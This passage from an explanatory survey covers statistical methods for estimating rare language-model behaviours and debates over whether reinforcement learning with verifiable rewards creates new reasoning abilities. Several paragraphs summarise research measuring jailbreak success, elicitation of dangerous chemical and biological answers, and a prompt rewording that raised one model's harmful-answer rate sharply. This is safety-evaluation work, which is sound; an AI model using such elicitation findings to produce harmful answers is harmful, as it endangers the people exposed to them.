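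Step-by-step rewards, or process rewards, apply the condition to each token instead of the whole response. After each token, a checker tests whether the response is correct so far. The relevant probability for each prompt is then the probability of its least likely correct token, given that all earlier tokens are correct. The token-level likelihood quantile ranks prompts by this probability. In the formula, the search term 1/Q(ε) becomes about L divided by the token-level quantile. It need not exceed about L × V, which is 4,096 in the experiment with 128 tokens.

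In that experiment, four of the 32 groups of prompts improved only with step-by-step rewards. The base model gave the correct responses in these groups a probability below 10⁻¹², and about four million attempts with outcome rewards, spread over all 32 groups, left the four near zero. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 mathematics problems. The post-trained model had higher likelihood quantiles over most of the range, but on the hardest problems both models had an estimated probability of zero of answering correctly. They took this as a sign that post-training had not extended the range of problems the model could solve. However, they drew only 64 samples per problem, and a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all 64.

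A checker for every step may not always be necessary. The optimal model might give each token at most twice the probability that the base model does, yet make a whole response of L tokens 2ᴸ times as likely. Foster and colleagues describe an algorithm whose running time depends on the smaller, token-level ratio, even though it receives rewards only for complete responses. The algorithm requires the optimal model to have the same linear, token-by-token form as the models it trains. In effect, this makes the value of a partial response predictable from its features, so the algorithm can learn which beginnings are promising without a checker for each step.

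### Where real models differ from the theory

The results on exploration and policy gradients mostly concern models with fixed features, while post-training usually changes every layer. This difference may not matter much, since Foster and colleagues point to some evidence that fine-tuning a deep network can behave much like training a linear model on fixed features. Nobody has shown that this holds for long reinforcement learning runs.

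The assumption of one correct response is further from practice. A mathematics problem usually has many acceptable solutions, so α should be their total probability. A forecaster should estimate it by counting how often samples succeed, not by looking up the probability of one reference solution. Step-by-step checking, which the theory assumes is free of mistakes, is also harder with many solutions, because the checker must determine whether a partial argument can still be completed instead of just comparing it with the correct text.

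The lower bounds describe the hardest tasks that satisfy the assumptions. Foster and colleagues prove theirs using a single prompt, which excludes the help that a real run can get from easier questions. The theorems also omit other sources of information, such as a hint in the prompt or SFT on a stronger model's solutions, which can make a good response likely before any search begins. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that best-of-N needs coverage, but that the minimum reinforcement learning needs from a base model is still unknown.

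## Estimating rare behaviour from a finite set of samples

To estimate a behaviour's tail mass, a forecaster samples n responses and counts the number, c, that show the behaviour. The obvious estimate of its rate is c/n. This estimate works well when c is large, but many of the rates that matter for training are so low that c is one or zero. The forecaster must then work out which rates are consistent with that count, or extrapolate from other prompts.

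### The pass@k estimator

In their work on code-writing models, Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k for a single problem from n samples, c of them correct:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of all groups of k samples that contain no success. If one of four samples is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. Putting the observed rate of 25% into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives only 44%, because this assumes drawing with replacement, which can pick the same failed sample twice. On average, the first formula gives the true pass@k, and this shortcut underestimates it for any k above 1.

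The formula only works for k up to n, so estimating pass@k for larger k requires extrapolation. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem and reported pass@k up to k = 100.

### When the count is zero

If a behaviour has rate p, the chance that n independent samples all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

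With no successes in 10,000 samples, the rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. One success is not much more informative, since the 95% interval runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. With ten successes, the interval narrows to between 1 in 2,100 and 1 in 540.

A training run much shorter than DeepSeek-R1-Zero's can still produce behaviours that the forecaster never sampled. A run of 200 steps with 512 attempts per step makes 102,400 attempts, so a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 attempts on any prompt would appear about ten times. To rule out a behaviour that would appear once in the run on average, the forecaster would need about 307,000 samples without an instance, three times the number of attempts in the run.

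If the 10,000 samples come from only 100 prompts, the bound of 3 in 10,000 applies only to the average rate on those prompts. Up to 3% of other prompts could still produce the behaviour every time. For a trait that could appear on any prompt, one sample from each of 10,000 prompts is therefore usually more informative than 100 samples from each of 100 prompts.

### Power laws in repeated sampling

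Success rates on many problems follow patterns that allow some extrapolation. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew 10,000 samples per problem from a range of base and post-trained models. Pythia-160M, a very small base model, solved 0.27% of a set of competition mathematics problems with one attempt each and 57% with 10,000. For most models and tasks, the average success rate roughly followed a power law:

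−ln(pass@k) ≈ a × k⁻ᵇ

The constants a and b differ between models and tasks. When pass@k is near 1, the left side approximately equals the share of problems still unsolved, so with b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts would halve that share. The law fitted poorly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal proofs. The eight Pythia models solved no competitive programming problems, so the law could not be fitted to their results.

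The power law is puzzling at first, because on any one problem the chance of k failures, (1 − p)ᵏ, falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirm the exponential fall on individual problems and trace the power law to the spread of p between problems. After k attempts, the problems still unsolved are mostly those with p below about 1/k. If the density of problems near p = 0 is D × pᵇ⁻¹, the average chance of k failures is

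∫ (1 − p)ᵏ × D × pᵇ⁻¹ dp ≈ D × Γ(b) × k⁻ᵇ

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant for a given b. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in k implies a density of this form. This explains an exception in earlier work on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's safety training. Every harmful prompt eventually succeeded against Llama 3 8B Instruct within the sampling budget, so there was no tail of nearly impossible prompts, and the success rate rose faster than a power law predicts.

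It therefore makes sense to estimate the distribution of p instead of extending the pass@k curve. In simulations, this cut Schaeffer and colleagues' error in the exponent b by a factor of about ten. But Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that this first version consistently underestimated pass@k at large k, while extending a straight line on logarithmic axes sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. They assume instead that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit its parameters α and β directly to the counts. A problem with no success in 50 attempts then counts as evidence of a low p, not as proof that p is zero. The forecast is

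pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. They also give each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, because easy problems reveal little about pass@k at large k. On mathematics, programming and jailbreak prompts, their forecasts were closer than those of both earlier methods for k up to 1,000.

A beta distribution assigns zero probability to p being exactly zero, so the forecast always approaches 100% as k grows. This cannot be right if, for example, some reference answers are wrong. The comparison data came from 10,000 samples per problem, so the tests provide little evidence about rates below 1 in 10,000.

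### Extrapolating to far more prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates to new prompts rather than to further attempts at the same ones. It forecasts how a fixed model will behave in a large deployment and does not predict how training will change the model.

They first take a sample of m prompts and measure each prompt's elicitation probability p, the probability that a response to it shows the behaviour. They then convert p into a score:

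ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and rank the prompts by score. The highest score marks the top 1/m of prompts, the second highest the top 2/m, and so on. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, for which the logarithm of the share of prompts above ψ falls along a straight line as ψ rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to a share of 1/n, which gives a forecast of the highest score among n prompts. Finally, they convert this score back into a probability.

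Suppose that among 1,000 prompts the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁴ and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁶. A line through just these two points implies that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the natural log of the highest probability by two thirds. The forecast for the highest probability is then about 0.002 among 10,000 prompts and 0.017 among 100,000.

The same line gives the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. Together with the measured probabilities, it also gives the chance of at least one instance when each of n prompts gets one response. Jones and colleagues tested all three forecasts on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The models included two versions of Anthropic's Claude and their base models. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution, which uses all m prompts instead of the top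 ten. The average errors, in powers of ten, were:

| Forecast | Extreme-value fit | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among n prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one instance | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but 72% of the extreme-value forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very bad forecasts must have raised the average. The extreme-value fit underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake for a safety evaluator. The extreme-value fit's average error fell from 2.0 with 100 prompts to 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal fit's barely improved. This is what one would expect if typical prompts are a poor guide to the worst ones.

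Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence, or of a keyword in it, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses per question and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. The average error for the highest probability was only 0.17 powers of ten. But fitting the line requires about ten prompts with a measured rate above zero, so direct sampling works only for behaviours that already appear within a few hundred responses to some prompts.

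A forecaster could apply the method to a base model and a sample of the training prompts to estimate how often a behaviour would appear in the first steps of training. Once training changes the elicitation probabilities, the fitted line no longer describes the model.

### Making rare outputs easier to sample

Several papers from 2026 reduce the cost of measuring p on a single prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling. They make the behaviour more common by adding a vector to the model's internal activations, sample from this altered model, and give each response y that shows the behaviour a weight of

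P(y) / Q(y)

where P is the original model's probability and Q the altered model's. The sum of the weights divided by the number of samples is an unbiased estimate of p. Suppose the alteration raises the rate from 0.0001 to 0.1 and makes every instance 1,000 times more likely. Then 500 samples contain about 50 instances, each with a weight of 0.001, and the estimate is 0.0001. With 500 ordinary samples there is a 95% chance of seeing no instance at all. On five safety-trained models, Angell and colleagues matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer.

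The method can fail if the altered model produces only some forms of the behaviour. The other forms rarely appear in the samples but have huge weights when they do, so most estimates are too low. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train an altered copy of the model and limit how far it moves from the original whenever the weights become unstable. The training needs no examples of the behaviour, only a differentiable score to guide the model towards it. For simple events with known probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, their method was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even including the compute used for training. In their tests, the approach of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which searches by repeatedly changing parts of a response, found no instances of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.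 The tests used GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, so it is unclear how well their method works on long reasoning by large models.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates rare behaviour without an altered model. The method pauses many responses partway through and uses the model's internal activations to group them by how likely they look to lead to the behaviour. It then copies the promising ones and drops some of the others. Suppose two of 100 partial responses look promising. The method might turn them into 50 copies that share their original combined weight of 0.02, and reduce the other 98 to 50 that share 0.98. The final estimate is unbiased even if the grouping is poor, though it will be noisier. The same samples can also be used for several definitions of the behaviour, which would help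 a forecaster check many traits.

Unbiased estimators can still return zero in most runs. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the related problem of estimating how often random inputs make a given token the most likely next one, using models of one to four layers. Some earlier methods often returned zero for rates of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹. Of the two methods that avoided this, theirs was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but a method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates counted more. Forecasters may therefore prefer one estimator for ruling out a dangerous behaviour and another for finding a promising base model.

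### Errors that large samples do not remove

More samples reduce chance error, but they also increase the number of wrong answers that the grader accepts by mistake. If a grader accepts one wrong answer in 1,000, a true success rate of 1 in 10,000 will appear to be 11 in 10,000. Lucky guesses also inflate the measured rate. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a pass@1,000 of 63%.

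One remedy is to read some of the successful responses. Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning behind 105 correct answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to school mathematics problems. Fifteen of these answers were to problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time. Of those, 11 had sound reasoning, one had faulty reasoning, and three were to a single problem whose reference answer was wrong. Lucky guesses were evidently uncommon at these success rates, but they could still make up most of the successes on a problem that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts.

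Graders also reject correct work. Brown and colleagues found that 35 of 122 competitive programming problems had tests that failed some of the dataset's own correct solutions. In SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could give different results for the same code. The grader planned for training, including its mistakes, is the right one for forecasting which attempts training will reward, but measuring the model's actual ability requires a more accurate grader.

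Sampling settings can change a rare behaviour's rate by orders of magnitude. If a behaviour depends on one token with probability 0.01 and the only alternative has probability 0.99, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the behaviour's rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. Chen and colleagues also used nucleus sampling, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up at least 95% of the probability. In this example, it would remove the behaviour, so no number of samples would reveal it.

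The prompt's wording can matter as much as its format. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful questions without trying to make them better at eliciting harmful answers. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the most effective of 25 rewordings raised the estimated rate at which Microsoft's Phi-4 gave harmful answers from about one in a million to 19%.

A model that fails every test prompt may still solve some of the training prompts. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) fine-tuned three small models on two operations on strings of digits, then used GRPO to teach them to combine the operations. Before GRPO, none of the models solved any of 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. Two of them never improved, but Gemma-3-1B reached an average pass@1 of 47.6%. Qu later found that, before GRPO began, Gemma had solved six of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts.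 The test problems may have been no harder than the training prompts. If the same share of them, 0.3%, were solvable in 64 attempts, a set of 150 would still have had a 64% chance of containing none.

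## Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond what the base model can sample

In Qu's experiment, Gemma-3-1B failed every test problem before reinforcement learning and solved nearly half of them afterwards. Researchers disagree about whether gains like this are new abilities or old ones that became easier to sample. If reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) only makes the base model's existing solutions more frequent, forecasters can identify the problems the trained model will be able to solve by drawing enough samples from the base model. They will miss some of those problems if RLVR can also produce solutions that the base model would almost never write.

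### Where the pass@k curves cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared RLVR-trained models with their starting points at values of k up to 1,024. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with trained versions released by other groups. The six benchmarks ranged from school word problems to the AIME. They sampled every model at temperature 0.6 with no worked examples in the prompt. For programming and image questions, the starting points were mostly instruction-tuned models, because few groups apply RLVR directly to base models in those fields.

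The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32B base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at k = 128. On the AIME, a trained model could be nearly 30 points ahead of its base model at k = 1 and still fall behind at larger k.

Curves cross like this when training makes some problems reliable to solve and others nearly impossible. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts, so its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@100 is almost 100%. If training raises the success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to 0.01% on the other, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@100 falls to about 50%. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen2.5-7B's results on Minerva. After training, more problems had success rates near 100%,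 fewer had rates of 10% or 20%, and more were never solved.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems. They tested it on 821 other problems from the same collection and on MATH500, an easier set:

| Training steps | Olympiad pass@1 | Olympiad pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
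| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

At step 150, the base model's pass@256 was only slightly higher than the trained model's on the olympiad problems, and it was lower on MATH500. Five other algorithms gave similar results, and three scored slightly above the base model's pass@256 on the olympiad problems. But between steps 150 and 450, the trained model's pass@1 on the olympiad problems rose by 3.2 points while its pass@256 fell by 4.4 points.

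Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning paths all exist in the base models already. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. For two AIME problems, they also measured the perplexity of the trained model's responses under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a low value means that the base model gives most of the tokens a high probability. The trained model's responses had perplexities as low as the base model's most typical responses.

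The perplexity result is weaker evidence than it looks. A 1,000-token response with a perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁹, as low as that of many other long texts. The result shows that the trained model writes in a style typical of the base model, but not how often the base model would find a correct solution. The pass@k curves are better evidence of that, but only for values of k small enough to sample in practice. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random tokens would produce a correct solution given enough samples.

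### Sampling from a sharpened base model

If RLVR only concentrates probability on responses that the base model already favours, it should be possible to get the same effect without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by sampling responses with probability proportional to

P(y | x)^α

with α = 4. If one response is twice as likely as another under the base model, it becomes 16 times as likely under this sharpened distribution. The method uses no reward and no information about which answers are correct.

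Sampling at a low temperature has a different effect, because it sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose that starting with token A leads to a single response with probability 0.4, while starting with token B leads to three responses with probability 0.2 each. At a temperature of 0.5, the model starts with B 69% of the time, because B's total probability is 0.6 and A's is 0.4. Under the sharpened distribution with α = 2, A has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B has 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so A becomes the more likely start. The sharpened distribution favours beginnings that lead to one highly probable response over beginnings that lead to several less probable ones.

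Calculating this distribution exactly would require a sum over every possible response. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the relative weights of two responses. The program takes a draft y, picks a random position, and rewrites everything after it to get a new draft y′. It replaces y with y′ with probability

min(1, [P(y′)^α × Q(y | y′)] / [P(y)^α × Q(y′ | y)])

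where Q(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing y′ when the current draft is y. The program does this ten times after each new block of 192 tokens. On MATH500, it generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

For comparison, Karan and Du used models trained with GRPO on mathematics problems only. The scores are for a single final response, and HumanEval is a set of programming problems:

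| Model and benchmark | Base | Low temperature | Sharpened | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |

Lowering the sampling temperature alone gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B two thirds of GRPO's gain on MATH500. Someone comparing a trained model with its base model can therefore mistake the effect of a sampling setting for the effect of training. Sharpening also preserved variety. Its pass@k on MATH500 was higher than GRPO's for every k greater than 1 and eventually converged with the base model's.

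Sharpening helped much less on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. On the 2024 problems, Karan and Du's sharpening method scored 9.6%, always taking the most probable token scored 16.7%, and the trained model scored 23.1%. On the 2025 problems, the scores were 13.8%, 13.3% and 22.9%. With sharpening, more responses ended in repetition or without a final answer.

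To find which token choices produced the gain, Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write each solution but substituted the trained model's most probable token wherever the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This raised pass@1 to 18.4%, which recovered about 90% of the gain from training. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and making the base model begin the same way was alone enough to raise its score to 13.2%. When the base model also used its own most probable token wherever the two models later disagreed, the score reached only 14.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from tokens that the base model did not rank first, and sampling more confidently from the base model would not have supplied them.

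In the same experiment, the base model and the trained model each solved about 61% of the problems in 256 attempts, so by the usual test training had not added coverage. But the two models combined solved 67.5%, which was significantly more than the trained model alone, although the lead over the base model could be due to chance. A trained model's own pass@k can therefore understate how useful its individual choices are. The result does not prove that training created new solutions, since 96% of the combination's tokens came from the base model.

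### Counting only sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that base models catch up at large k partly because flawed reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer. Their version of pass@k counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and its DAPO-trained version, using an 8B reasoning model from DeepSeek to judge each solution several times.

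Under this stricter count, the trained model stayed clearly ahead of the base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The gap was largest on the 2025 problems, which were published too late to be in the base model's training data. There was little difference on MATH500, where the base model soon produced sound solutions, and none on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suspect that the DAPO training set, which contains only mathematics problems with whole-number answers, did not prepare the model for Minerva's physics problems.

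Yue and colleagues had made a similar check by hand, reading the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On the school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For the 2024 AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could guess without reasoning. The base model had sound solutions for five of the six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six.

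Six problems are too few to settle the question for the AIME. Wen and colleagues' evidence covers many more solutions, but it depends on the judge's accuracy. At k = 1,024, a single mistaken approval can make an unsolved problem count as solved, and a judge that is too strict with a base model's less orderly writing would exaggerate the gap. The trained model still scored highly when a solution counted only if every verdict on it was favourable. Yue and colleagues also saw the curves cross in programming, where guessing is a less plausible explanation because a wrong program rarely passes all its tests.

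Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose that a share c of attempts use sound reasoning, which leads to a correct answer with probability a, while unsound reasoning does so with a lower probability b. With large groups, the average advantages under GRPO are

sound reasoning: (1 − c)(a − b) / s
unsound reasoning: −c(a − b) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the rewards. If c is 20%, a is 90% and b is 10%, these come to +1.46 and −0.36. An unsound attempt that happens to reach the right answer still gets an advantage of +1.69, but most unsound attempts fail, so on average training makes unsound reasoning less common.

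This pressure disappears once every answer is correct, because all the advantages are then zero. After 180 steps of Wen and colleagues' DAPO run, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those solutions contained flawed reasoning.

### Longer and more varied training

The NVIDIA team behind the ProRL project and its ProRL-1.5B models offers another reply, that most RLVR runs are too short and too narrow to produce new abilities. According to Wen and colleagues, the team suspects that earlier experiments stayed in a single field, often mathematics, and ended before real exploration began. The team trained with GRPO for much longer and on more kinds of tasks, and periodically reset the reference model for the KL penalty so that the trained model could keep changing. They reported new reasoning patterns, but also some loss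 in pass@k.

Wu and colleagues, several of whom worked on ProRL, tested its models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The starting model had already been through SFT, so it was not a pure base model. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised pass@1 from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle tasks, the trained model still led at the largest number of attempts tested. On a leg-counting task, the trained model scored 28% and the starting model 4% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model scored 30% and the starting model 40%.

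Of the 48 questions the second ProRL model newly solved, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits the claim that the choice of field matters. But it also lost 113 questions outside mathematics that the starting model had solved. Every other model in the study lost more questions than it gained, although the differences were often small. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with 14 billion parameters, gained 16 and lost 23. It already solved about 85% of the questions, so it had little room to improve on these benchmarks.

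Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with SFT and, separately, with DAPO. On Minerva, the DAPO model did better with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but with 256 attempts it solved 55.1% of the problems, compared with 66.9% for the SFT model and 63.2% for the base model. SFT maintained or increased coverage on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four and increased it on the two sets of AIME problems. Yue and colleagues found a similar advantage for a model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions from its much larger R1, which had a higher pass@k than its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k they tested. A base model's pass@k is therefore an even less reliable ceiling when the planned training includes SFT on another model's solutions.

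A model trained with RLVR learns nothing from problems it never solves, so *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum of training problems chosen to help the model work up to the hard ones. This can only help if the abilities the model learns on easier problems carry over to harder ones.

### Learning to combine skills

One way to test this is to teach a model two skills separately and see whether reinforcement learning can teach it to combine them. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with artificial functions that transform strings of characters. They first fine-tuned a model on the individual functions and withheld combinations such as f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the model to apply one function to the result of another, and this skill transferred to new settings. They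 conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can teach new skills by combining old ones.

This does not necessarily contradict the pass@k evidence. If a model applies each of f and g correctly 90% of the time, it may occasionally apply them in sequence without any training on combinations. RLVR could reinforce those rare successes until the model combines the functions reliably, including in longer chains that it would almost never have solved before. Yue and colleagues would call the first successes existing behaviour, while Yuan and colleagues call the resulting general ability a new skill.

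*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* studies a transformer pretrained on chains of simple symbol-rewriting rules. This leaves less room for guessing or memorisation, because the model's training data is known exactly and every step it writes can be checked. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more samples. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts helped at first but then stopped improving it.

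In other experiments, skills did not combine so easily. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning on two separate mathematical skills often exceeded 69% accuracy on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that required both, which the training had not included. Consistent with this result, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while training on individual skills was not always enough for the combined tasks.

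Training on combined problems can fail too. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of three to five small algebra problems, where each answer fed into the next. Reinforcement learning worked well if the earlier SFT data had included some two-part chains, but brought no improvement without them, even though the model could solve the separate parts. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The two results would be compatible if Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve some combinations by chance while the other model could not.

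### Amplification, composition and acquisition

Qu proposes that whether RLVR creates new abilities depends on what the base model can already do, and distinguishes three cases. In the amplification case, the base model sometimes produces complete solutions, and reinforcement learning can make these more frequent. In the composition-limited case, the base model can do every step but rarely or never puts the steps together. In the acquisition-limited case, the base model cannot reliably do at least one of the steps, so Qu suggests further supervised training before or alongside reinforcement learning.

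To find out which case applies, a forecaster first measures pass@k at the largest k the compute budget allows. The forecaster then gives the model each step of a known solution separately, starting from the correct intermediate result, and records its lowest success rate on any step. It also helps to supply the first few steps of a solution and measure how often the model finishes it. If its success rate rises sharply, the difficulty probably lies in choosing and connecting the steps.

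Qu's string task was a small test of this scheme. Operation F moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and operation G adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. For example, F turns 48213 into 82134, and G then turns 82134 into 12134. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G, and the model was rewarded only if every intermediate result was correct.

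Qu prepared six versions of each of three models. Some learned only F, and others learned both operations. Some then received 100 or 300 examples of combined problems. Every version went through the same 150 GRPO updates, three times with different random seeds. The table gives the average pass@1 before and after GRPO:

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
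| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

The versions that learned F and G separately performed each operation almost perfectly. GRPO still didn't improve the two Qwen models, because they never produced a complete solution for it to reinforce. A hundred examples of combined problems were enough to change this. Gemma improved without those examples, plausibly because it could solve six of the 2,000 training prompts. Qu found these six only after seeing the result, so a new experiment would have to confirm that so few are enough.

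Of the 18 versions, nine solved at least one test problem in 64 attempts before GRPO, and all nine improved. The other nine solved none, and only Gemma's improved. Whether a version had solved any problem before GRPO therefore correctly predicted whether it would improve in 17 of 18 cases, but predicted the size of the gain much less well. Qwen2.5 with F and 300 combinations rose from 0.5% to 39.9%, while the version that had also learned G separately and then seen 100 combinations rose from 4.6% to only 31.1%.

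The tests of separate steps were less useful. After learning F and 300 combinations, all three models failed almost every test of G alone, although they sometimes used G correctly within a longer solution. Someone relying on those tests would have wrongly expected GRPO to achieve nothing. Qu acknowledges that the experiment does not show whether testing the separate steps improves a forecast based on complete solutions.

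GRPO also increased pass@64 in several cases, whereas pass@256 fell in Yue and colleagues' longer runs. For Qwen2.5 with F and 300 combinations, pass@64 rose from 9.3% to 55.1%. With only 64 attempts per problem, Qu could not tell whether the earlier version would have caught up at larger k.

### From small models to frontier systems

The base models in these comparisons have roughly 1 to 32 billion parameters, and many of the training runs lasted only a few hundred steps. Frontier developers use larger models and train them for much longer, which could shift the results in either direction. A stronger base model is more likely to get every step of a hard problem right at least once, which gives RLVR more correct samples to reinforce. Longer training also makes rare successes more likely to turn up. But coverage fell as training continued in Yue and colleagues' runs and in some of Wu and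 colleagues', and neither study provides evidence that scale alone would prevent this.

Frontier systems also learn from tasks very different from one-shot mathematics problems. An agent that runs a program and reads the error message receives information that the base model did not produce, and it can use that information in its next attempt. Yue and colleagues suggest that such repeated interaction might allow RLVR to go beyond the base model, so their results do not establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general. However, when the reward depends only on the final result, a model of any size can still have no successes to reinforce.

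None of these comparisons includes a frontier model of 2026 and its base model. Outside researchers usually cannot compare the two for closed systems, because the developers do not release the base models. They can compare DeepSeek-V3-Base with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, since DeepSeek has published both. With 1,024 attempts at each of 30 AIME problems and a limit of 16,384 tokens per attempt, the comparison would take at most about 500 million tokens per model. Harder problems would be more informative, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero already solves most AIME problems with one attempt. If both models eventually solve nearly all the AIME problems, the curves will meet whether or not training has added anything.

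## Measurements before training that predicted the result of reinforcement learning

Drawing a thousand samples per problem shows roughly which solutions reinforcement learning (RL) could reinforce. A developer choosing between ten checkpoints would prefer a test that takes less compute and either ranks them or predicts their scores after RL. Researchers have tried at least seven kinds of measurement, often on models that had already had some supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

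### When a high score misleads

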